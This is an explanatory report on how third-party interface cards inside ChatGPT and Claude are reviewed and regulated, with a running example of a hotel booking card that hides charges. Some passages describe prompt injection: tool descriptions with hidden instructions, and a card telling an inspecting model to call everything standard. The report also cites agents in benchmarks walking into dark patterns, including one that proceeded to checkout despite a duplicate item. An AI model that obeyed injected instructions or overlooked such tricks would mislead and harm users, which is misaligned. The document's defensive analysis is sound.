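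### Full screen and messages in the user's name

Besides full screen, a third party's view in ChatGPT can request a pop-up box, which OpenAI calls a "host-controlled modal". ChatGPT opens the box, but the third party supplies the page inside it, so a user could easily mistake it for a message from ChatGPT.

Browsers normally let a web page fill the screen only just after the user clicks or presses a key. A host could set the same condition for views, but a click doesn't show that the user wanted full screen. A user who clicks "Enlarge photo" might get a full-screen imitation of a conversation with the assistant. A safer rule would allow full screen only through a button that the host draws outside the frame. This would slightly annoy people using a map or an editor, where they expect the button to be inside.

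A rule that lets a view post messages in the user's name only after a click has the same weakness, because a click on a photograph could still post "I accept the non-refundable rate". The host could instead put the company's text in the message box as a draft for the user to send. This adds a step to every exchange, so the host might use drafts only for messages that agree to something or ask for another tool. It could post other messages, such as "Show me the next three hotels", directly with a label naming the company.

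A weaker safeguard would be to give these messages less power than ones the user types. In *Bug*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that a view's message appeared as the user's own but didn't make ChatGPT call a tool, while the same words did when he pasted them in. Imposing this limit deliberately could stop a hotel card from getting the model to search someone's email, but it would also break legitimate cards that rely on such messages.

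| Limit | Status |
|---|---|
| No collecting passwords or card data | A written rule in ChatGPT |
| No browser dialogs or standard clipboard access | A technical block in ChatGPT |
| Payment box drawn by the host | Exists in ChatGPT, for selected partners |
| Scanning relayed messages for passwords and card numbers | Proposal |
| Full screen only through the host's own button | Proposal; the MCP Apps specification leaves approval to the host |
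| Messages in the user's name only as drafts | Proposal; the specification makes consent optional |
| No HTML from unreviewed servers | Proposal |

### Stricter rules for unreviewed servers

A host has less reason to trust a server that nobody has reviewed, so it could limit that server to text, the host's own forms and declarative interfaces, and allow HTML after a review. A2UI's project page calls graded permissions of this kind "trust ladders".

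Parts of this already exist, such as ChatGPT's confirmation prompts for custom apps and its payment box for selected partners. OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec* describes another beta, in which ChatGPT opens an approved partner's checkout card directly. Partners must use a standard name and input format for the card and its tool.

A complete ban on unreviewed HTML would hinder people who build tools for themselves or a small team, and developers who need to test a card before submitting it. The host could let developers run HTML on their own accounts but not share it until it passes review. Workspace administrators could make an exception for their own company's servers.

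OpenAI has given unreviewed apps more freedom than listed ones to embed other web pages. In April 2026, its *Apps SDK* documentation let any developer test views that did this, but warned that such apps were often not approved for broad distribution. That is sensible for testing, as long as thieves can't persuade ordinary users to switch on developer mode. Phone users face a similar danger when a caller talks them into installing an app from outside the official store.

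OpenAI has since relaxed the rule for listed plugins. By October 2026, these plugins could embed pages from the server's own domain, including complete editors and administration screens. Developers still have to explain what each page does and who controls its domain, and OpenAI may reject a plugin if it can't assess the content.

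## Checking interfaces before and after they reach users

Reviewers can't assess everything a view will display, because prices, headings and warnings arrive later with the search results. Review can still keep out some dishonest companies and make the rest identify themselves. How much more it achieves depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic check and what a company can change after review.

### Getting into the directories

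Before OpenAI lists a company's plugin, the company has to verify its identity under the name it wants to publish. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, it also has to prove that it controls the plugin server's web domain by placing a code from OpenAI at a set address there. OpenAI scans the server's tools automatically. The company then gives the review team five requests the plugin should handle, three it should refuse and a video demonstration. If users have to sign in, the company also supplies a test account with sample data.

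After approval, most plugins appear only when someone searches for them by name or follows a link. OpenAI picks a few for the directory's main pages or for suggestions in conversations, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*.

The identity check makes it harder for a thief to publish under a hotel chain's name. But a verified company can still be dishonest, and its legal name can mislead users, as a researcher showed by registering a second "Stripe, Inc."

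Anyone with a paid individual plan can submit a connector, Anthropic's term for a third-party server connected to Claude. The submitter describes the connector, states whether the underlying service is their own, and accepts seven policy statements on matters such as financial transactions and the collection of conversation data. Anthropic then scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it. The submitter must own or control the server's domain, but Anthropic doesn't require technical proof.

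### Verified, Community and Custom

Claude labels each connector according to how closely Anthropic has examined it.

| Label | What Anthropic has done | What the user sees | Can Claude suggest it? | Can its views embed websites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Tested each tool and checked the connector against the directory policy | A checkmark | Yes | Yes |
| Community | Scanned it automatically | A "Community" label, and a reminder before connecting | Yes | No |
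| Custom | Nothing | A "Custom" label; Claude can mark its open views "Unverified" | No | Yes |

The checkmark on a Verified connector means less than many users will assume. Anthropic tests the connector's tools for "quality and compatibility" and says the label "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* said the same review covered "quality and security". The new wording is more accurate, but few people who see the checkmark will read it. Experience with the browser padlock suggests that some will think the checkmark means the company behind the connector is honest.

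Companies can't apply for the Verified label. According to Anthropic, an automatic process selects connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users, and reviewers then test every tool in each one. This focuses review on the connectors that most people use, but a connector's usefulness doesn't reliably indicate its risk. An attacker can profit from a false sign-in card that fools only a few people, and a connector with few users may never get a close review.

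Claude can also suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation, including Community ones. A user might reasonably take that suggestion as a recommendation, even if nobody at Anthropic has looked at the connector in depth. In that case, her main warning is the reminder she sees before connecting.

#### Servers from outside the directory

A user can bypass the directory by entering a server's address herself. Claude never suggests these custom connectors, and Anthropic leaves most precautions to the user, such as connecting only to organisations she trusts and watching for changes in how tools behave.

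A thief can make a custom connector easier to add by sending the user a link that opens Claude's "Add custom connector" window with the name and address already filled in. Anthropic lets any developer create such a link. According to Anthropic, Claude displays a notice that the details came from an external link, and the user has to confirm them. This is a sensible safeguard, but the thief can also tell the user to expect the notice.

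Among directory listings, Anthropic lets only Verified ones embed websites or have a permanent entry point in Claude's menus, but custom connectors can do both. Developers need this for testing, but it also means that an unreviewed server can do more in Claude's interface than a Community connector that has passed a scan.

ChatGPT users can now add a custom server without switching on developer mode. They tick a box labelled "I understand and want to continue" below a risk warning, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. The tools they can then use depend on their plan. In workspaces, an administrator must publish the server before other members can use it, and ChatGPT keeps the approved list of tools fixed until an administrator accepts an update. OpenAI makes the organisation responsible for deciding whether the server is safe.

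OpenAI does some checking of custom servers by blocking known malicious domains and moderating tool calls, according to its whitepaper. Its newer help page is less firm than the whitepaper about confirming write operations, and says only that ChatGPT "may ask" for confirmation, depending on permissions and context.

### What the rules forbid

Both companies have written rules for their directories, which differ most on deception and imitation.

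| Subject | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the host | No impersonation or copycat designs; no suggestion that OpenAI made or endorses the plugin | No claim of endorsement without approval; no specific rule against copying Claude's interface |
| Deceptive design | No misleading designs or hidden behaviour | No specific rule for interfaces; descriptions of tools must match what they do |
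| Advertising | No advertisements | No advertisements, sponsored content or paid product placements |
| Data collection | Only what the task needs; no passwords, card data, health records or government identifiers | Only what the connector needs; nothing taken from Claude's memory, chat history or the user's files |
| Sales | Physical goods only, normally on the company's own website | No money transfers or financial transactions on the user's behalf |

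Anthropic can make written exceptions to its rules on advertising and transactions. It also requires connectors to follow its general usage policy, which prohibits fraud, so the false "session expired" card would break the rules in either directory.

The two sets of rules cover dark patterns less clearly. Neither mentions countdown clocks or pre-ticked boxes. OpenAI could probably apply its ban on misleading designs to a false countdown clock. It also prohibits services built on negative-option billing, which treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, and a pre-ticked breakfast box is a minor example of this. But a company reading the rules in good faith could miss the connection, and reviewers might disagree about which boxes count.

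The advertising bans can discourage disclosure. If HotelFinder ranks a hotel first because the hotel pays more commission, labeling it "Sponsored" gives the reviewer evidence that HotelFinder has broken Anthropic's rule on paid placement, while labeling it "Best match" does not. Under OpenAI's rule, it is unclear whether ranking by commission even counts as serving an advertisement. A ban works better than a label if the host can detect violations, but here the evidence is in HotelFinder's contracts.

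The most detailed rules concern text that the model reads. For example, both companies forbid tool descriptions that tell the model to prefer one service over another or that contain hidden instructions. This focus makes sense because such text can take control of the assistant, and a program can search for it. OpenAI lists four common reasons for rejecting a plugin: a failed connection, wrong results in the test cases, undisclosed user data and inaccurate labels on tools. Misleading interfaces are not on the list, though reviewers may still reject them when they see them. A company preparing its submission therefore learns mostly how to make its tools work.

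### What a company can change after approval

Suppose HotelFinder passes OpenAI's review in March with an honest card. The table shows which later changes OpenAI checks before users see them.

| What HotelFinder changes | OpenAI's check |
|---|---|
| The plugin's name or description | A new submission and review |
| A tool or its description | An automatic check; the old version stays in use until the new one passes |
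| The outside addresses its view can contact | An automatic check |
| The view's HTML, at the same address | None required |
| The hotels, prices and messages in the search results | None required |

The gap in the last row would let the false "session expired" card through. The fourth row shows a second gap, which is that HotelFinder can replace the template itself. ChatGPT will display the new template within about an hour, as long as it works with the tools OpenAI has approved. OpenAI scans listed servers daily but warns developers that server changes "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them". HotelFinder could therefore add a password field in June to a card that had none in March.

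OpenAI could close the second gap by keeping a copy of the approved template and displaying only that copy. Developers would then have to wait for a review to fix a broken button, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a review takes. That wait seems reasonable for cards that take orders, but perhaps not for a weather map. The first gap is harder to close because some text has to change constantly. Hotel prices change by the minute, so a card that shows them would be useless if every new piece of text needed approval.

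OpenAI used to be stricter about changes to tools. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer called jbrodriguez described changing one tool description after approval and finding that ChatGPT still used the old one. The developer was told on OpenAI's forum that any such change needed a new version and another review. Automatic checks have since replaced that step, which is faster for honest developers but means that people see fewer of the changes.

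Anthropic is less strict. According to one of its pages, a company can change its listed server's tools just by deploying the change. An earlier copy of that page added that there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic has removed that phrase, and its directory policy now mentions ongoing reviews but gives no schedule. Anthropic checks plugins for Claude more closely, scanning their files again whenever the developer updates them.

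Changes made after listing can also affect consent prompts. A company labels each of its tools as read-only or as able to change or delete things, and Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking the user each time. If HotelFinder relabelled its "book room" tool as read-only after listing, the user might not see the prompt that would have told her about the booking. OpenAI holds back changed labels until they pass its automatic checks.

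#### Showing the reviewer a different card

A dishonest company can also deceive reviewers during the approval process. OpenAI's reviewers sign in with a test account that the company created, so the company's server can recognise them and show them a card without the extra charges. The company also writes the test requests, so it can leave out any that lead to the misleading screen.

The host could check the interface again later, using ordinary accounts at random times and from different countries, and compare what it sees with the approved version. This is practical for a hotel search that anyone can use, but much harder for a bank or a company's payroll system, where the host can't simply open an account.

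### What app stores and browser extensions suggest

Evidence of what review can do goes back further for phone apps. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) studied a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices. Google's official store accounted for 87% of all installations but only 67% of installations of malicious or otherwise unwanted apps. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations but more than 10% of the unwanted ones. The official store was therefore safer, although most unwanted installations still came from it because most people use it.

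Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that browser extensions containing malware had stayed in Google's store for an average of 380 days. Google said that less than 1% of installations from the store in 2024 included malware, so a typical user's risk was low. But users didn't rate the dangerous extensions lower than others, which suggests that many users never noticed a problem.

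These studies counted harmful software, which a scanner can sometimes identify from its code. A card with a false clock contains no harmful code, so it might stay available longer. But OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike an app store, see much of the traffic between a user and a server, and could use it to find bad cards sooner.

To address a version of the template problem, Chrome now requires extensions to include all their code in the package that reviewers inspect. Extensions can download only data afterwards. ChatGPT's rule for views is looser because a company can replace the code too.

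### How well programs detect dark patterns

A host with thousands of connectors can't have people look at every card, so it needs a program to choose which ones they should check. The best-known detectors read screenshots. *AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) found 67% of the dark patterns in its test set of phone and web screens, and 66% of its detections were correct. *Unveiling the Tricks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did better on phone apps. It found 77% of the dark patterns, and 82% of its detections were correct. Both are older than current vision models, which may well be more accurate.

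Detectors that read an interface's structure can produce fewer false alarms, as Uddin and Hajira's best program did on artificial interfaces. But even a low error rate matters when deceptive cards are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cards were deceptive, a program with the same accuracy would catch 74 of them and also flag about 50 honest ones. A human reviewer would find that list useful, but a host that automatically removed every flagged card would punish many honest companies.

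Some dark patterns can't be detected from a single screenshot or piece of code. A screenshot can show a countdown timer at 4:59 but not whether it restarts after reaching zero. A hidden charge appears only on the last screen, and a claim that two rooms are left looks the same whether it is true or false. To find the hidden charge, a program has to go through the whole booking, and to check the timer, it has to come back later, as the shopping-site crawler did.

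A program could also repair a card instead of rejecting it. Guo and colleagues describe work by Schäfer and colleagues in which AI models corrected some dark patterns on fairly simple websites by rewriting the page's code. A host that did this would change another company's interface without its agreement, and a mistake could break a legitimate booking.

### Whether the assistant could check the card for its user

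The user asked for a room under 150 euros and didn't mention breakfast. The assistant has access to that request, so it could compare the card with it and tell her about the ticked box. Two studies of AI agents operating websites suggest how reliable such help would have been with 2025 models.

Guo and colleagues built SusBench, a benchmark of 313 tasks, by inserting dark patterns into live websites. Overall, people avoided the patterns in 67.5% of cases, while the five agents avoided them in 62.4% to 68.3%, with the agent running on GPT-5 doing best. The table shows how often people and agents avoided the unwanted outcome for the five types of pattern that caused the most trouble.

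| Dark pattern | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| Preselected options | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Trick wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Disguised advertisements | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Pop-up advertisements | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |

None of the differences between people and an agent on any single type were statistically significant, so the table doesn't prove that agents are worse with ticked boxes. But an assistant that leaves the breakfast box ticked at least as often as its user does would be poor protection against this tactic.

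The agents' performance seemed to depend on what they could see. The two agents that worked only from screenshots avoided 83.9% of disguised advertisements. Two others, which also received the page's code, avoided fewer than half. In some cases their software had outlined a fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. The code helped with pop-ups because it revealed a close button that was hard to see. A host that wants its model to check cards should probably supply both screenshots and code.

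Tang and colleagues also read the reasons agents gave for each step to see whether they had recognised a trick. None of the six agents identified more than six of the 16 dark patterns. They avoided others by luck, for example by choosing the first reasonable item and ignoring an emotional appeal next to a different one. One agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noticed that a shop had put a duplicate item in the cart but still went to the checkout.

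Both studies gave agents a task to finish, which may have caused much of the problem. A model that only inspected the hotel card would have no booking to complete and no reason to overlook the extra item. Neither study tested such a model. AI Watchdog used a separate model for inspection, but only to check the text of a chat.

An assistant can also pause to ask the user. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, the two purpose-built agents in the study, stopped for confirmation before some sensitive steps, such as accepting terms of service. Tang and colleagues also had 22 people complete half the tasks alone and watch recordings of Operator doing the other half. People avoided preselected options 80% of the time when supervising and 33.3% when working alone. Avoidance was higher with supervision for ten of the 16 patterns and lower for two. However, only about 11 people did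 each task under each condition, and supervisors often avoided a trick by stopping the whole task when the agent did something unexpected, which left the task unfinished.

GPT-5 was the newest model in either study. The strongest assistants at the end of 2026 are several generations beyond it and may be much better at this. SusBench is public, so a host could run it on its current model before relying on that model to protect anyone, and again with each new release.

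The host can't read what is inside the sandboxed frame, but it relays the template and the search results, so it could assemble a copy of the card on its own computers for the model to inspect. The copy might lack pictures that the view loads from other addresses. The company could also hide instructions in the card telling the model to treat everything on it as standard, and a model that followed them would reassure the user about cards that should worry her.

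### Reports, logs and removal

Anthropic says it measures how many people use each listed connector, how often the connector's tools fail and how quickly they respond. These figures can reveal a broken server but not a deceptive one. The false "session expired" card would look healthy on all three measures, because it would be fast, free of errors and perhaps unusually heavily used on the day it appeared.

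Logs are more useful for establishing what happened. Anthropic logs what is sent to a tool and what the tool returns. If a guest complained, those records could show that HotelFinder had sent the words "session expired" to her card, or that she had never chosen breakfast. They might not include the template, which HotelFinder could have replaced since. A host could easily keep a copy of each version it displayed, and would then know exactly what she had seen. Storing the completed cards as well would preserve more evidence but also more personal information, including anything a guest had typed into the wrong field.

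Users can report a card that every automatic check has missed. OpenAI reviews these reports and can investigate, restrict or remove a plugin, and the developer can appeal. Anthropic can remove a connector for any reason, including user complaints, but accepts no duty to monitor the connectors it lists. It directs people who find a malicious server to its bug bounty programme, which pays security researchers for finding flaws, but a hotel guest is unlikely to look there.

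Reports also come mainly from people who realise that something went wrong. A guest who overlooked the breakfast box may never notice, and the good ratings of the browser extensions suggest that this would be typical. A host could instead look for indirect signs, such as a high rate of cancellations soon after booking. It could also show a small random group of guests its own version of the breakfast question, with the box left empty. If 5% of that group ordered breakfast, compared with 60% of guests who saw HotelFinder's card, the host would have good evidence against the card without judging its design.

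Users may still be able to reach a server after it is removed from the directory. Anyone who has its address can add it to Claude as a custom connector, so a thief could send the same victims a link with the details filled in. A host can prevent this only by blocking the server, as OpenAI does with known malicious domains, but the thief can then move to a new domain. To get back into OpenAI's directory, he would also need another verified identity, which is probably the most expensive thing for him to replace.

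## Who is legally responsible for a deceptive interface

A host can remove a dishonest company from its directory, but that doesn't refund the users who were deceived. Refunds and penalties depend on a law that applies to the company, the host or both. Most consumer laws clearly apply to the company. It is less clear whether they apply to the host, because no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a third party's interface inside an AI assistant. The nearest guidance comes from older cases about websites, app stores and advertising networks.

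### A travel club hidden in a booking

Suppose HotelFinder's card offers the room in Lisbon with a button marked "Book for €240". In pale grey text under the button, HotelFinder discloses that booking also starts a free month in its travel club, which then costs €15 a month. The user doesn't notice the text. HotelFinder has her payment card number from an earlier stay and charges the membership to it. She finds the charges on her bank statement five months later, after four payments totalling €60.

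The assistant's model chose HotelFinder's tool. The host had scanned the tool automatically, put HotelFinder's name above the card and relayed the user's click, but none of its employees had read the grey text.

### The FTC Act and other companies' deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive commercial practices in the United States. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and accurate small print doesn't excuse a misleading button. It would probably consider HotelFinder's card deceptive.

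The host is responsible for its own statements. If the assistant had told the user that she would pay 240 euros in total, the FTC could make the untested argument that the host had misled her, even though the figure came from HotelFinder.

A useful precedent for HotelFinder's statements is *FTC v. LeadClick*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision. LeadClick ran an advertising network whose members promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. The court held that a company is liable for deception if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control the deceptive content. A host can block any card, so it arguably has that authority. Its knowledge is harder to prove. An automatic scan that missed the grey text probably wouldn't count as knowledge, but a hundred complaints about the travel club might.

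The ban on unfair practices covers any practice that causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, even if no one made a false statement. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that this test could reach platforms that secretly block people's AI agents. In 2016, a federal court applied the test against Amazon, which had billed parents for purchases that their children made without their consent inside other companies' apps. A host that takes payments through its own payment sheet is in a similar position. The precedent is weaker in the travel club case because HotelFinder, not the host, charged the card.

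### Subscriptions and the Amazon Prime settlement

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers online subscriptions and other negative-option billing. A company that bills this way must clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. HotelFinder's grey text would probably fail the first two requirements. If a separate company ran the club, ROSCA would also forbid HotelFinder from giving that company the customer's card number.

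The FTC used both laws against Amazon over its Prime membership. It accused Amazon of burying the cost and automatic renewal during sign-up and misleadingly labeling the opt-out options, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) reports that, shortly before the settlement, the judge found that Amazon had violated at least one part of ROSCA.

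Amazon and two of its executives settled with the FTC on 25 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for about 35 million customers, with a maximum of $51 each. But Amazon was selling its own subscription through its own interface, so the case doesn't help decide whether a host is liable for a third party's deceptive interface.

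The FTC also wrote a "click to cancel" rule in 2024 that would have made subscriptions easier to leave. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect, because the FTC had not followed the required procedure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Eighth Circuit Cancels Click-to-Cancel* (2025). The ruling brought back a 1973 rule that covers only "prenotification plans", as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. In these plans, such as book clubs, the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer refuses.

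In March 2026 the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking by asking for public comments, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) notes that the agency kept enforcing the rule's principles through the FTC Act and ROSCA. HotelFinder is therefore still not free to hide its club, even though the rule was vacated.

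### California's definition of consent

Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through a dark pattern isn't consent. The act defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The state's regulations treat the designer's intent as relevant but not decisive, so a company can't defend a misleading box just by saying a language model put it there.

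This definition concerns consent to the use of personal data. It could invalidate the user's agreement to let the club sell her travel history, but she would need other laws to recover the 60 euros. It applies to both the host and HotelFinder, but normally only for the consent each relies on.

### European consumer and privacy law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements, the omission of important information and aggressive selling. It covers HotelFinder and the host's own commercial practices, such as hiding that a company has paid for a higher place in search results. The directive also covers anyone who acts on a trader's behalf. A host that only displays the card could deny acting on HotelFinder's behalf, but this would be harder if it also took the payment and kept a fee. No court appears to have decided whether an assistant's host acts on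 a trader's behalf.

The Consumer Rights Directive may also give the user a simpler remedy. An online order button has to make clear that clicking it creates an obligation to pay, or the customer isn't bound. In a 2022 case about a hotel room booked through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that this must be judged by the words on the button alone. "Book for €240" gives the room's price but not the club's, so she could argue that she never agreed to pay for the club. The directive also entitles customers to a refund for extras that a trader sold them through a pre-ticked box, which would cover the breakfast.

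The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs her personal data, not her purchases. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent under the GDPR. HotelFinder doesn't need consent to use data that the booking itself requires, but it might need consent for tracking or marketing.

Another 2019 ruling by the same court is more useful for deciding what the host is responsible for. An online clothing shop, Fashion ID, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop shared responsibility for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By an analogy that is also untested, a host might share responsibility for the personal details it sends HotelFinder, but not for HotelFinder's later misuse of them.

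### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids providers of online platforms from using an interface that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It applies only to online platforms, which are services that store information for their users and make it available to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. It also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. The travel club falls under the directive, so Article 25 probably wouldn't apply to it even if the assistant were an online platform.

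The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the serious risks its service creates. The decision doesn't cover Claude or other assistants.

A search engine isn't automatically an online platform, so the designation doesn't settle whether Article 25 applies to ChatGPT. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had already argued that ChatGPT combines a search engine with elements of a platform, partly because it stores and offers custom GPTs. ChatGPT's plugin directory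 strengthens that argument because the Commission has treated Apple's and Google's app stores as online platforms since 2023.

The duty to assess risks may matter more than Article 25, though it wouldn't get the user's 60 euros back. The Act's list of risks includes harm to consumer protection, so OpenAI could have to consider deceptive cards. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million users, and that the Commission hasn't designated the chat function in its own right. They think there is a case for including the chat function in the assessment as a related system.

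### The AI Act's threshold for harm

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's draft guidelines do not require that a human intended the deception. The ban applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

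Freshfields notes that significant harm includes financial and economic harm, but 60 euros is unlikely to be significant for most people. The law also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that using the same trick on a million guests crosses the threshold. No regulator appears to have tested this argument in a subscription case.

For the ban to apply to HotelFinder's card, an AI system must also be using the technique. A fixed web page with grey text doesn't become an AI system because an assistant displays it. The ban is more relevant to a company whose model redesigns the card for each guest to find whatever makes her overlook the club. Ordinary personalisation wouldn't be enough. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, using AI to match advertisements to people's preferences isn't inherently manipulative.

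### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would close part of the gap in Article 25. Article 10 of the proposal would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces for every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would then matter little whether ChatGPT was a platform, a search engine or both.

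The proposal adds a list of designs that would always be illegal, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), companies also couldn't turn a free trial into a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted. HotelFinder's club would break that rule even if the text described it clearly. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

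A host's responsibility would depend largely on whose interface the card is. HotelFinder designs the card, but the host operates the chat around it and decides how to display it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the matters that still need careful consideration. The proposal makes brands responsible for ensuring that the influencers they use follow the rules, and lawmakers could write a similar duty for hosts.

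None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force.

### India's list of banned designs

India has had specific rules since November 2023, when its Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines on dark patterns. The guidelines list 13 patterns, including false urgency, basket sneaking (adding items without consent), disguised advertisements, nagging and subscription traps. The travel club could count as basket sneaking, and as a subscription trap if HotelFinder made it hard to cancel.

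The guidelines apply to sellers, advertisers and all platforms that systematically offer goods or services in India. They prohibit anyone, "including any platform", from engaging in a dark pattern. This brings the host closer to liability than most of the American and European rules do. But a host could argue that HotelFinder is the one offering the rooms, and that displaying another company's card isn't engaging in a dark pattern. The authority doesn't appear to have decided either point for an assistant.

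### How the rules apply to the travel club

| Rule | HotelFinder | The host |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Covered | Covered for its own statements; for HotelFinder's, probably only if it knew. Undecided for assistants |
| ROSCA | Covered, because it charged her | Probably not covered here. Undecided if the host's payment sheet had taken the money |
| California's consent rule | Covered for consent to use her data | Covered for consent it relies on itself |
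| EU consumer law | Covered | Covered for its own practices. Undecided whether it acts on HotelFinder's behalf |
| GDPR | Covered for her data | Covered for its own use of her data. Undecided whether it shares responsibility for what it sends |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Not covered unless it runs an online platform | Undecided whether an assistant is an online platform; the exclusion probably removes this case anyway |
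| AI Act | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Digital Fairness Act | Would be covered | Would be covered for its own interface. Undecided whether that includes the card |
| India's guidelines | Covered | Undecided whether it offers the service or engages in the practice |

The case changes if the user told the assistant to complete the booking and the assistant clicked the button. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers such unwanted transactions under the American law of agency, which governs when one party can make agreements for another. Under that law, an agent can sometimes bind the person it acts for without her permission if the seller reasonably believed she had given it. HotelFinder could hardly rely on that belief after hiding the club in grey text. But if the club's terms were prominent and the assistant accepted them anyway, the user might have a better complaint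 against the host than against HotelFinder.

### Whether the host should be liable

The best argument for making the host liable is that it has more control than anyone except HotelFinder. Its model picked HotelFinder, and it decides whether the card appears, how large it can be and what appears next to it. It can also compare complaints from thousands of guests, while each guest sees only her own bill. If HotelFinder is in another country or has gone out of business, the host may be the only company that can pay.

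The host's control is limited, though, because it can't see HotelFinder's contracts or count its empty rooms, and the text on the card can change after a review. A host that had to pay for every false statement might admit only large hotel chains, which would hurt small hotels and leave guests with fewer choices. These objections are strong for a false claim that only one room is left, but weaker for a subscription that goes through the host's own payment sheet, where the host could require HotelFinder to declare the recurring charge.

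A rule based on knowledge could also discourage hosts from looking. A host that never read the grey text could say it knew nothing, a defence it might lose by reviewing every card carefully. European law reduces this problem because voluntary checks don't by themselves remove a host's protection. It also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store or send. Neither rule protects a host that finds the hidden club and leaves it there.

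Revenue makes the host's position harder to defend. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each completed purchase. A host that took a share of the club's monthly charge would profit directly from guests who overlooked the charge. Newspapers also earn money from advertisements without being liable for every false one, so revenue seems a better reason for liability when the host earns more from the deceptive version of a card than from an honest one.

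#### Protection for intermediaries

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the United States, an online service isn't treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. HotelFinder wrote the card, so a host would probably use this defence first. But the defence doesn't cover content that the host helps to create. If the assistant summarised the offer and left out the club, a court would have to decide whether the summary was HotelFinder's information or the host's.

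Section 230 also protects a host less when the host does more than publish. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block a Santa Monica, California, law that forbade HomeAway and Airbnb to process bookings for unlicensed homes, because the law regulated the bookings and not the listings. A host that completes the payment may therefore have less protection than one that only displays the third party's interface.

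The Digital Services Act protects services that store information for others from liability, as long as they don't know the information is illegal or act quickly once they do. It is unclear whether a host that fetches a card from HotelFinder's server "stores" it. A platform where people buy from traders is also not protected from liability under consumer law if the presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or someone under its control, is supplying the information or product.

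This exception gives attribution labels legal value whether or not they change many decisions. A host that clearly shows HotelFinder's name has a better argument that guests knew who was selling than a host that lets HotelFinder use the host's colours and typeface and leaves out the title bar. Browser research suggests that many people would misread even a clear label, but the legal test is based on an average consumer, and no court has ruled on what that consumer understands when she sees a card inside an assistant.

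#### Terms that leave vetting to the user

Some hosts tell users to connect only to servers they trust. Other AI companies place more responsibility on users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of AI companion apps, found that the terms of every app it examined implied that users alone were responsible for how the service worked, including what the model wrote.

Terms meant to protect a host from liability can't stop a regulator from enforcing the law, because the regulator hasn't agreed to them. EU law also cancels standard terms that create a significant imbalance against the consumer. American courts are often more willing to enforce terms users have accepted, so the same clause could protect a host in one country but not in another.

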